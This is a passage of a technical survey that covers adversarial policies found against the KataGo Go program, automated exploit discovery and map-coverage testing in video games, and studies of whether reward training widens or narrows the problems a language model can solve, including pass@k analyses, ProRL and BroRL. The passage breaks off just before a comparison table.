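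### Training an opponent to find the mistake

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a separate program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played against versions of KataGo that did not learn from the games. It faced early, weak versions first, then stronger ones, and finally ones that searched more. When planning its moves, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

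The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Its training used only 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained another adversary against the protected version of KataGo. This adversary learned to induce KataGo to build a ring of stones, called a cyclic group, and then to capture the ring. Training it took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

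The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before its ring of stones was captured.

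The adversary was a weak Go player that human amateurs could beat, but it could steer games against KataGo into positions that KataGo played badly. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Wang and colleagues also found that the adversary's attack worked well against a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training, so roughly quadrupling the self-play training budget had not removed the flaw. A much earlier version resisted this attack but had other weaknesses.

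### Each repair left another opening

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where the attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. From this small share of well-chosen starting positions, KataGo soon learned to defend against the original adversary, which it had not learned from years of normal self-play.

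It did not protect KataGo against adversaries that kept learning. The table shows cyclic attacks by the original adversary and by later ones trained against improved versions of KataGo. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows do not measure steady progress or decline.

| Go program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
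| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

More search helped KataGo defend against the adversary. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 search visits.

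Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo could beat every earlier adversary, given enough search. They then trained a new adversary from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

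They built the transformer program to test whether the convolutional design, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board, caused the vulnerability. A transformer can relate distant points directly, yet this program was also vulnerable. Wu's explanation of how KataGo miscounts may still be right, but the convolutional design can't be the whole cause. The scarcity of cyclic groups in self-play would affect both kinds of network.

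Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. It reduced the probability of a successful attack, measured on 24 games from Wang's team, from 70% to 24%. But these games were a fixed set of attacks, and Tseng and colleagues had found that fixed attacks are fairly easy to defend against. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary to look for other weaknesses.

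In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that rings vary in size, in what is inside them and in how many liberties each group has, so the number of combinations is enormous. An adversary probably finds one or two that work and keeps using them, so training KataGo on those examples may not help it with the others.

Finding more of them takes a lot of compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an approach that may take less compute because it doesn't train an opponent. It searches for varied situations where a game-playing program fails, but an opponent would still have to be able to bring about those situations in a real game.

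In 2026, KataGo's developers released their own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play but gives no results against cyclic attacks. In August, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that Ke Jie, a winner of eight world titles, said people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing in a confused way, even after giving the program nine stones. His remarks fit the cyclic attack, but he didn't name the attack or the program's version. The most recent careful tests are therefore of the May 2024 version.

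### Twenty runs that found two strategies

Wang's team found the cyclic attack only after blocking the passing trick. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) automated this process to test *NHL 26*, an ice hockey game from Electronic Arts. They wanted to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper before players did.

In the first experiment, a forward learned to score in 20 independent runs, each with a different random seed. It learned a snapshot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in the other eleven. All the shots of each type came from similar positions. The learning method already rewarded entropy, which encourages varied actions, but this did not lead to other strategies.

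The RAID method trains agents one after another. When an agent has finished training, RAID records its average shooting position and its most common type of shot over 100 goals. Later agents get no reward for scoring with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position, so they have to find another way to score.

Ten rounds of RAID took 14 hours and found ten strategies, including the two from the ordinary runs. Fuchs and colleagues repeated this with another seed and again found ten. They showed their first results to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already discovered. Some of the others may have been legitimate ways to score rather than flaws.

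Lack of computing time alone does not explain why the ordinary runs failed. The 20 runs took between 16 and 152 minutes each, or between 5 and 51 hours in total. But 20 runs are too few to show that a larger number would also fail. If each run had a 10% chance of finding at least one of the other strategies, 20 runs would miss them all about 12% of the time. The result is strong evidence only against a combined chance above about 14% per run. Several hundred runs might have found more, but they would have taken much more computing time.

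RAID also had diminishing returns. Fuchs and colleagues continued one experiment for 30 rounds, which took 48 hours. Each of the first ten rounds produced a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time, compared with six of the next nine and three of the last eleven. Searches with the two seeds found partly different strategies, so a tester who fixes a flaw can't assume the repair worked just because the next search doesn't find the flaw again.

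The method depends on a good definition of "different". One agent learned to shoot from two places, and about a third of its shots came from outside the two-metre circle around their average position, so later agents could earn rewards for repeating those shots. Some agents scored without shooting, which the original software didn't record because nobody had expected it.

### Covering a map

RAID searches for different ways to win, but game testers also need to know which places a player can reach. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) measured this directly in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They built a map of 500 by 500 metres, with walls to climb, elevators and sequences of difficult jumps, and had 320 agents explore it at the same time.

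They treated positions more than about five metres apart as different states. An agent's only reward came from a visit count that all the agents shared:

reward = 0.5 × (1 − number of visits / 500)

A new position was worth about 0.5, falling to 0.25 after 250 visits and to nothing after 500. New runs usually started from positions that the agents had reached only rarely, much as in Go-Explore's return step.

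In about 24 hours, the agents covered roughly 90% of an estimated 25,000 reachable positions. They also found places players were not supposed to reach, and one escaped through a wall where the researchers had deliberately removed the collision barrier.

Gordillo and colleagues compared these agents with others that chose starting positions by the same rule but acted at random. The random agents reached only the easy areas, and running them for longer did not get them through the difficult jumps. Random actions were enough for Go-Explore in Atari games, but here the agents also had to learn how to move.

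This is unusually direct evidence that extra attempts can fail where a directed learner succeeds. It doesn't show how much the novelty bonus contributed, because the random agents could not learn at all. Coverage also counted only positions, so reaching a familiar place at an unusual speed would not count as a new state, even if it triggered a bug.

### The missing comparison

The games show that a system can gain a great deal from a larger budget and still handle rare situations badly. In hide-and-seek, larger runs helped because competition kept rewarding new discoveries. In Go, self-play did little to help KataGo handle cyclic groups, but an adversary with a seventh of KataGo's compute found this weakness. The adversary had no novelty bonus, and its advantage came from learning to beat one fixed opponent.

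None of these studies shows how much ordinary training would match a steered search, because each comparison changed something besides the amount or direction of search. Wang's adversary had access to KataGo's network, RAID used a human definition of what counted as different, and Gordillo's random agents could not learn.

A better experiment would train the same learning system in the same game with and without steering, at one, ten and a hundred times some starting budget. At each budget, both versions would need several seeds and the same total compute, including any compute used to train adversaries. Researchers could then count the states each version reached. They could also train new adversaries against each version, since a system can reach a state without playing well there. If ordinary training caught up at ten times the budget, steering would mainly save compute. If its coverage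 levelled off while the steered version kept finding new states, a larger budget alone would be a poor substitute for steering.

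## Does reinforcement learning widen or narrow what a language model can solve?

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than these games because researchers can keep a copy of the model from before reward training, called the base model, and give both versions the same questions and number of attempts. When Yue and colleagues did this in 2025, the base models usually caught up with their trained versions and then overtook them as the number of attempts increased. Other researchers have reported trained models that solve problems their base models cannot. Later experiments found both gains and losses in the same models, so the dispute is now mostly about which are larger, and on what kinds of problems.

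### Questions gained and lost

A total score can hide these changes. Nemotron-1-7B, an Nvidia model, solved 12 of the 50 questions in a language test both before and after reward training, but only ten of the questions were the same. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the two versions question by question and sort the questions into four classes:

- *Kept*: both versions solved the question at least once.
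- *Gained*: only the trained version solved it.
- *Lost*: only the base model solved it.
- *Never solved*: neither version solved it.

The models with up to 7 billion parameters generally made 8,192 attempts per mathematics question, and the 14-billion-parameter models made 4,096. In other subjects, these models made 2,048 or 1,024 attempts per question. OLMo, an open model tested only on mathematics, made 256.

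| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model, including two not in the table, lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small Nvidia model trained with reinforcement learning for unusually long, lost almost four questions for each one it gained.

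These counts partly depend on how many questions each base model had already solved, since only those could be lost. ProRL's base model solved 2,563 questions and failed 841. After training, the model failed about 7% of the questions it had previously solved and solved about 6% of those it had previously failed. For Nemotron-1-14B, the figures are 0.9% and 1.6%, so the gain is larger than the loss when measured this way. But the questions a base model fails are the hardest ones, and some may have faulty answer keys, so these percentages don't give a fair comparison either.

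Chance also affects which class a question falls into. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and the same unchanged model is run for two batches of that size, almost half the time one batch would contain a solution and the other would not.

However, luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, 175 of the 223 changes were losses, which luck can't explain. For Nemotron-1-14B, luck would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed 23 to 8 about 1% of the time. The equivalent figure is about one time in seven for OLMo and about a third of the time for Phi4-Reason-Plus. The evidence for a net loss is therefore strong for the first two models and weak for the other two.

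Wu and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned, before and after ProRL training, to solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. These solutions became less probable on questions the model could solve only before training, and more probable on those it could solve only afterwards. This supports the idea that training really changed which questions the model could solve. But the solutions also became less probable on questions that neither version solved, so part of the drop was not specific to the lost questions.

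### The same training can do both

Wu and colleagues gave an earlier version of ProRL and its base model up to 16,384 attempts per question on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a computer can generate and check. The counts above don't include these puzzles.

| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest budget | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
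| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| BoxNet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Training made the model succeed far more reliably, but the base model caught up or nearly caught up at the largest budget.

The result was different on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes. The base model solved 35% of the questions in 16,384 attempts, about the same share as the ProRL-trained model solved in 512. The base model therefore needed about 32 times as many attempts, and the gap showed no sign of closing.

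Leg counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals, shows the reverse. ProRL led on the first attempt and solved 30% of the questions with two attempts, but it was still at 30% with 1,024, while the base model kept solving new questions and overtook it. For nearly every question, ProRL apparently gave mostly the same answer on each attempt, whether right or wrong.

ProRL's training included Reasoning Gym puzzles, so it rewarded the model for this kind of task. Cheng and colleagues found that performance on BoxNet can improve even when the training contains only mathematics. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps of GRPO, then gave each version 1,024 attempts per test question.

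| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| CodeContests | 63.1% | 63.7% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| BoxNet | 34.0% | 51.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Training on mathematics raised the single-attempt score in all six mathematics comparisons but lowered the score with many attempts in five of them. On BoxNet, both models solved a larger share of problems in 1,024 attempts after training. Qwen's lead over its base model grew from 6 percentage points with one attempt to 17 with 1,024. Gemma's single-attempt score fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, while the share it solved in 1,024 attempts nearly doubled.

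The effect also depends on the choice of training problems. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, its BoxNet result rose further, to 67%. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark, its single-attempt score rose from 20% to 32%, but the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts fell to 60.5%, below the base model's share.

The mixed training sometimes changed Qwen's success rate on a programming question by more than luck can plausibly explain. One question was to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, for example by sorting the list first. After the mixed training, Qwen failed all 1,024 times because every program it wrote was too slow. On another question, about switching on lamps, it went from no successes to 74.

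### Do trained models use new strategies?

The sorting example suggests that training changes which method a model uses. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming from Qwen before and after the mathematics training. An OpenAI model described the strategy in each answer and grouped the answers that used the same one, without being shown which version had written them. A second OpenAI model checked the labels.

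After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies across 16 answers, eight of which used binary search, a fast way to find an item in a sorted list. The trained model used binary search in all 16. Fewer strategies can be an improvement, because the count includes methods that don't work.

At the same time, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This might look like evidence that training taught the model new strategies, but 16 answers miss a lot. The chance of missing a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time is

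(1 − 0.05)^16 = 0.44

or 44%. If it uses the strategy 1% of the time, the chance is 85%.

Some of the 12.7% would therefore appear even without training. Suppose the base model has four strategies for a question and uses them 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the time. A batch of 16 answers then contains 3.1 strategies on average, close to the measured 3.24. If the same model writes another answer, there is about a 5% chance that its strategy was missing from the first batch, compared with 12.7% for the trained model.

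Training likely changed something, but a second batch of base-model answers would be a much better control than a made-up example. In the clearest case, the trained model used binary search in 11 of 16 answers and the base model in none. The base model's zero count shows only, with 95% confidence, that it uses binary search less than about 17% of the time on that question. Training probably made the strategy much more common, but the base model may well have had it already.

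### What pass@k cannot show

A model can solve a question by luck. Cheng and colleagues report that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen's base model solved 100% of the questions when given 1,024 attempts at each, and the trained version solved 97.5%. But each question has four options, so random guessing has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. The base model's perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that it knows science. The trained model never picked the right option on a few questions, perhaps only because it guesses less.

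The same problem affects many of the apparent losses. The answer to a leg-counting question is a single whole number, so a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to be right by accident. This may partly explain why the base model overtook ProRL. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers became much less varied during training. In 32 attempts at a mathematics question, the base model's answers were on average about as varied as 3.7 equally common answers, compared with 1.9 for ProRL.

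Wu and colleagues note that their checks may accept a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning, and they cite work in which trained models compare better when the reasoning is graded too. Yue and colleagues, however, checked hard grade-school problems by hand and found sound reasoning behind nearly all of them. Lucky guesses therefore probably don't explain all the losses, but nobody has shown how many they explain on the tests above.

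A second difficulty is that AIME has only 30 questions a year, and Qwen's opposite results on the 2024 and 2025 tests come from two questions each. On the 2024 test, the trained model failed two questions that the base model had solved, one in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in one. On the 2025 test, the trained model solved two questions that the base model had not, one in 24 attempts and the other in one. Only the change from 0 to 24 is clearly more than luck. Cheng and colleagues calculate that if gains and losses were equally likely, a result this uneven would occur half the time on each test. The drop from 90% to 83.3% is therefore very weak evidence that training narrows what a model can solve.

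A model that fails a question 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to 0.29% on it. A "gained" question may therefore have gone from one success in 2,000 attempts to one in 500, an ordinary improvement in reliability that happens to cross the test's threshold. Likewise, the model may still solve a "lost" question if given slightly more attempts.

Sampling settings can completely remove a method that training has made only slightly less likely. Wu and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p threshold of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 95%. Suppose one token decides between two methods, and before training the network gives the usual method a probability of 80% and the rarer one 20%. If the sampler applies the temperature first, as is common, these become 91%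 and 9%, and both methods stay available. If training then shifts the network's probabilities to 90% and 10%, the temperature turns them into 97.5% and 2.5%. The usual method now exceeds the threshold on its own, so the sampler removes the rarer one.

A question that needs the rarer method would then count as lost, although training would not have erased the method, since the network still gives it a probability of 10%. The loss would still matter to anyone who uses the model with these settings. Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' temperature and still found a gap, so the settings probably aren't the only cause.

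### Better answers or better formatting?

An automatic check may reject a correct answer because it is in the wrong format. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated correctness from formatting by grading each answer twice. The strict grade required the correct number inside a special marker, as the training reward did. The lenient grade accepted the correct number without the marker.

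Brief reward training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but its lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the improvement in the strict score came from the model putting its answers where the strict grading checked for them.

Du and colleagues then analysed the network with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that training strengthened mostly responded to things like arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. When they strengthened these features in the untrained model, its strict score rose to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's.

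Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising the lenient score to 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that test. The model therefore seems to have learned the format first and improved its reasoning more slowly. This result comes from one small model, and the researchers' attempts to confirm the cause in larger models were inconclusive.

Formatting could also explain part of the widening on BoxNet, where the answer has to be a structured list. Wu and colleagues rewrote their prompts and corrected common formatting errors before scoring the answers, and ProRL kept its lead. That makes formatting a less likely explanation for their result, although their corrections would miss any errors they hadn't anticipated.

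### Problems chosen because the base model failed

If reward training teaches a model to solve new problems, it should help with problems that the base model has failed many times. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a test of this in *MATH-Beyond*. They started with 53,682 competition-style problems and removed those with unsuitable answers, then those that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved within 16 attempts. From a random sample of the rest, they kept problems for which at least one of two stronger OpenAI models confirmed the answer.

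They then gave each of 21 smaller models 1,024 attempts per problem. At least one model failed every attempt on 181 of the problems. Each base model is tested on the problems among these 181 that it failed itself.

| Base model | Trained model | Training | Problems base failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reward | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | ProRL, version 1 | Reward | 115 | 9 (8%) |
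| DeepSeek 1.5B | ProRL, version 2 | Reward | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| DeepSeek 7B | Skywork-OR1 | Reward | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

The gains from reward training are modest, and the smallest may not be real. As in the RAPO comparison, the base model scores 0 because of how the researchers chose the problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that each doubling of the number of attempts adds roughly the same number of solved problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 66 of the 181 problems in 1,024 attempts, or about six or seven for each of the ten doublings from a single attempt. A second batch of 1,024 attempts would double the total again and so solve about six more problems.

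This estimate is rough, but it matches DeepScaleR's result and is more than half the result for the better version of ProRL. To find out what reward training added, researchers would have to rerun the base model on the same problems.

The test also can't detect losses, because the base model starts with no successes. Skywork-OR1 has the best result of the four reward-trained models here, but in the earlier count it lost 86 questions and gained 26. Both results can be correct, because a model can gain a fifth of a set of hard problems and still solve fewer problems overall.

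The problems are not especially hard for people. GPT-5 rated their median difficulty for humans at 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, and it gave none of the 41 problems that every base model failed to solve a rating above 6.5. The problems at the limit of a model's ability depend on the model, so difficulty for humans is a poor guide to which ones they are.

Du and colleagues reach a different result because their test is much less strict. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B one attempt at each problem before reward training and one after, always choosing the most probable next token. They found 29 grade-school problems that the model solved only after training. When they sampled the base model 64 times per problem, it solved all 29.

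The base model had already solved these problems in 23.5% of single samples on average, and four samples were enough for 60% of them, so they were well within what it could already solve. This is a good reason to distrust claims of new abilities that rest on one attempt per problem, but it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning can help with problems that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts.

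### Learning from written solutions

Models trained by distillation did much better on MATH-Beyond than models trained with rewards. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B learned from long solutions written by a stronger model, so their training included steps that their own attempts might never have produced. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like, because the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

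Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems in two ways. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions. The other learned from rewards with DAPO. Each version then made 256 attempts at every question in six mathematics tests.

The fine-tuned model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six tests, while the reward-trained model solved fewer on four. Excluding AIME 2024, the fine-tuned model solved 97 questions that the base model missed, and missed 46 that the base model solved. For the reward-trained model, those counts were 45 and 110. On the Minerva test, the reward-trained model solved 41% of questions with a single attempt, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned model. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 67%, the base model 63%, and the reward-trained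 model 55%.

This is strong evidence that the loss of coverage comes from the way the model learns, since coverage can rise with the same network and problems. But fine-tuning can also harm performance in ways these tests don't measure. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a Qwen model, its scores fell on all 14 tests in other subjects. Qwen3-14B-Base, trained on the same solutions, scored lower on ten of the 14.

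Some of this drop must come from a change in how the models answer, because both fell to 0% on a test with yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would do better. The tests also did not measure coverage over many attempts, so the models may still have had knowledge that more attempts would reveal. Even so, fine-tuning a model to solve more mathematics problems could make it much less useful for other work.

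### When training widens reach

Cheng and colleagues conclude that large gains in coverage mostly appear where the base model rarely succeeds. This is partly because coverage has more room to grow there. On MATH500, Qwen's base model left only 11 of the 500 questions unsolved, so training could add at most 11 questions to its coverage but could lose many more. On BoxNet, it left two-thirds unsolved.

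Reinforcement learning does not always help where the base model leaves room for improvement, though. On Minerva, the base model of the earlier ProRL version left 77 of 272 questions unsolved after 8,192 attempts. ProRL solved none of those 77 and failed on 22 questions that the base model had solved. On a test of 433 short factual questions, it gained three and lost 26. The factual result fits the view that pre-training limits what a model can solve.

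Wu and colleagues suggest that the puzzles where they found widening also require several operations that the base model can often perform separately but rarely combines without a mistake. In a plan with ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 80% raises the chance that the whole plan works from about one in 1,000 to about one in nine. A modest improvement in each step can therefore let the model solve many new problems, even if it has learned no new steps.

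This explanation also fits Qu's experiment with five-digit strings, where Gemma learned to combine two operations it already knew. But Wu and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. They compared finished models whose training differed in many ways, so they can't tell which difference caused the gains.

### How to settle the dispute

Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a newly solvable problem. Almost no text is strictly impossible for a language model to produce, so a testable standard might be that the base model solves the problem less than once in a million attempts and the trained model solves it at least once in 1,000.

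The problems should have answers that nobody can guess, such as proofs that a computer checks line by line. Researchers would sample two batches of answers to each problem from the base model, using the first to choose the problems and the second to measure how many it solves by luck. They would repeat the reinforcement learning several times from the same base model, and also train a version on written solutions. All versions would sample without cutting off unlikely tokens, and the prompts would include examples of the required format so that the base model doesn't fail just because it formats its answers wrongly.

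The main obstacle is cost. Showing with 95% confidence that a success rate is below one in a million takes about three million failed attempts on each problem. The trained model can make this cheaper, because its correct answers show where to look. If π is the base model, π′ the trained model and y an answer, then

base model's success rate = average over answers from π′ of [ 1 if y is correct, otherwise 0 ] × π(y) / π′(y)

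For example, suppose half of the trained model's answers are correct, and each of these is 100,000 times less probable under the base model. The base model's success rate is then 0.5 / 100,000, or one in 200,000. A few thousand answers from the trained model could be enough to estimate this rate, which would take hundreds of thousands of attempts to measure with the base model. The method works best for short answers. With long ones, the ratio between the two models' probabilities varies enormously, and the estimate is usually too low if the base model can solve the problem in other ways that the trained model seldom uses.

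If the second batch of base-model attempts solved as many of the chosen problems as the trained model did, the apparent widening would be due to luck. If the base model's success rates were around one in 100,000, training would have made rare solutions common, which would help anyone who can't run 100,000 attempts. Success rates far below one in a million would be the best evidence that reward training can produce solutions that sampling the base model would almost never find.

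## More training steps or more attempts per problem?

Reward training can strengthen a rare solution only if the solution turns up in the training rollouts. A developer therefore has to decide how to divide the training budget, which is the product of three numbers:

C = B × n × M

The total number of rollouts is C = B × n × M, where B is the number of problems per training step, n is the number of rollouts per problem (the group size) and M is the number of steps. With 128 problems per step, ten million rollouts allow about 4,900 steps with groups of 16, or about 150 steps with groups of 512. More steps let the model build on what it has just learned, while larger groups give it more attempts at each problem before the next update.

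### Three thousand steps

With ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, Nvidia tries to improve models by training them for more steps. *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes more than 3,000 steps of training on mathematics, programming and three other kinds of task, starting from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. By its account, conventional runs last a few hundred steps and cover one kind of task.

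Long runs often stall because the model's answers become too similar. A group of near-identical answers usually gets identical rewards, which give the model nothing to learn from. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Nvidia kept the answers varied. They sampled rollouts at a temperature of 1.2, because training at 0.6 became unstable early on. The usual limit on how far one round of updates can push a token's probability is about 20% in either direction, but they allowed increases of up to 40% so that unlikely tokens could become more probable faster. As in DAPO, they discarded groups with identical rewards.

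They also kept a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model. This penalty grows as the trained model drifts, until it outweighs the reward and progress stops. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the trained model (every 200 to 500 steps in ProRL v2). After each reset the model can drift just as far again, so the penalty limits how fast the model changes more than how far it changes in total.

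NVIDIA reports that scores with one attempt and with many attempts both rose over thousands of training steps, and that the model solved tasks that its base model had always failed. Wu later found such gains on some puzzles, but more losses than gains overall. The average puzzle score rose by 54.8 percentage points, but part of this improvement was in formatting, as *Scaling Up RL* notes that the base model had failed even simple puzzles because it put its answers inside the wrong marker.

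Progress then slowed. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports an average mathematics score of 60.14 after 2,000 steps and 61.69 after 3,000. Another 225 steps raised it to 62.08, and 310 more after that left it at 62.02. The score on Reasoning Gym, the collection of puzzles, rose from 61.29 to 62.10, then fell to 61.45.

This is thin evidence for a plateau at 3,000 steps, since it comes mostly from the last 310 steps of a single run. The mathematics score rose about as fast in the first 225 extra steps as in the thousand steps before them, and the programming score was still rising when the run ended.

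### How a correct answer can lose probability

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, suspected that the ProRL model had stalled because 16 rollouts per problem were too few. After its first 3,000 steps, they continued training it with 512 rollouts per problem.

Their argument starts from a simplified model that makes one choice from a fixed list of answers, some correct and some wrong. Correct answers earn R_c, say 1, and wrong ones earn R_w, say −1. In one training step, the total probability of all correct answers changes by

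ΔQ₊ = (η/N) × [ (R_c − S)·Q₋·A + (S − R_w)·Q₊·B + S·(Q₊·U₋ − Q₋·U₊) ]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and N is the number of rollouts. Q₊ and Q₋ are the total probabilities of the correct and wrong answers. The other quantities depend on which answers the group contains. A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct answers in the group, and B (no longer the number of problems) is the same sum for the wrong ones. U₊ and U₋ are the sums of squared probabilities for the correct and wrong answers that no rollout produced. S is R_c times the total probability of the sampled correct answers plus R_w times that of the sampled wrong ones, so it is positive when the correct ones outweigh the wrong ones.

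The first term is the gain from rewarding the correct answers in the group. The second is the gain from penalising the wrong ones, which frees probability for correct answers. Neither term can be negative. The third term covers answers outside the group. If S is positive, the step lowers the scores of all these answers, which helps when the wrong ones have the larger effect and hurts when the correct ones do. If S is negative, the step raises their scores and the effects reverse.

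For example, suppose there are only three possible answers and the group misses the rarer correct one. With η/N = 0.1, the formula gives these changes:

| Answer | In the group? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | Yes | 50% | 52.01% |
| Rare correct answer | No | 10% | 9.94% |
| Wrong answer | Yes | 40% | 38.05% |

The model is now more likely to be right but less likely to give the rare correct answer. A small part of that loss comes from the direct push, since S is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Most of it comes from the fact that probabilities must add up to 1, so the rare answer's probability falls when the common answer's score rises. In ordinary GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, which removes the direct push in this simple setting, but an answer can still lose probability.

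*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) proved more generally that the missed correct answers can lose probability even while correct answers as a whole gain it. A developer tracking only the average reward would see steady progress and miss this loss.

Larger groups reduce the problem because they miss less. An answer with probability p adds p² to U₊ or U₋ if the group misses it, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. Its expected contribution is therefore p²(1 − p)^N. The factor p² does not depend on the group size, so the contribution falls exactly as fast as the chance of missing the answer:

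| Probability of the answer | Missed by a group of 16 | Missed by a group of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | almost never |
| 1% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 95% |

Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 helps most in finding answers that the model gives around 1% of the time, and helps little if the model gives the answer only once in 10,000 attempts.

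Liu and colleagues also simulated 1,000 training steps with 128,000 possible choices, of which 10,000 were correct. With very large groups, no correct choice ended up less probable than it started, but the largest groups had 51,200 rollouts, far more than anyone uses on one problem in practice. The theory covers only a single training step and a single choice, whereas a real answer contains thousands of choices, all made by the same network.

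### What changed besides the group size

The table compares the two ways of continuing from the 3,000-step model. The scores are averages over many single attempts.

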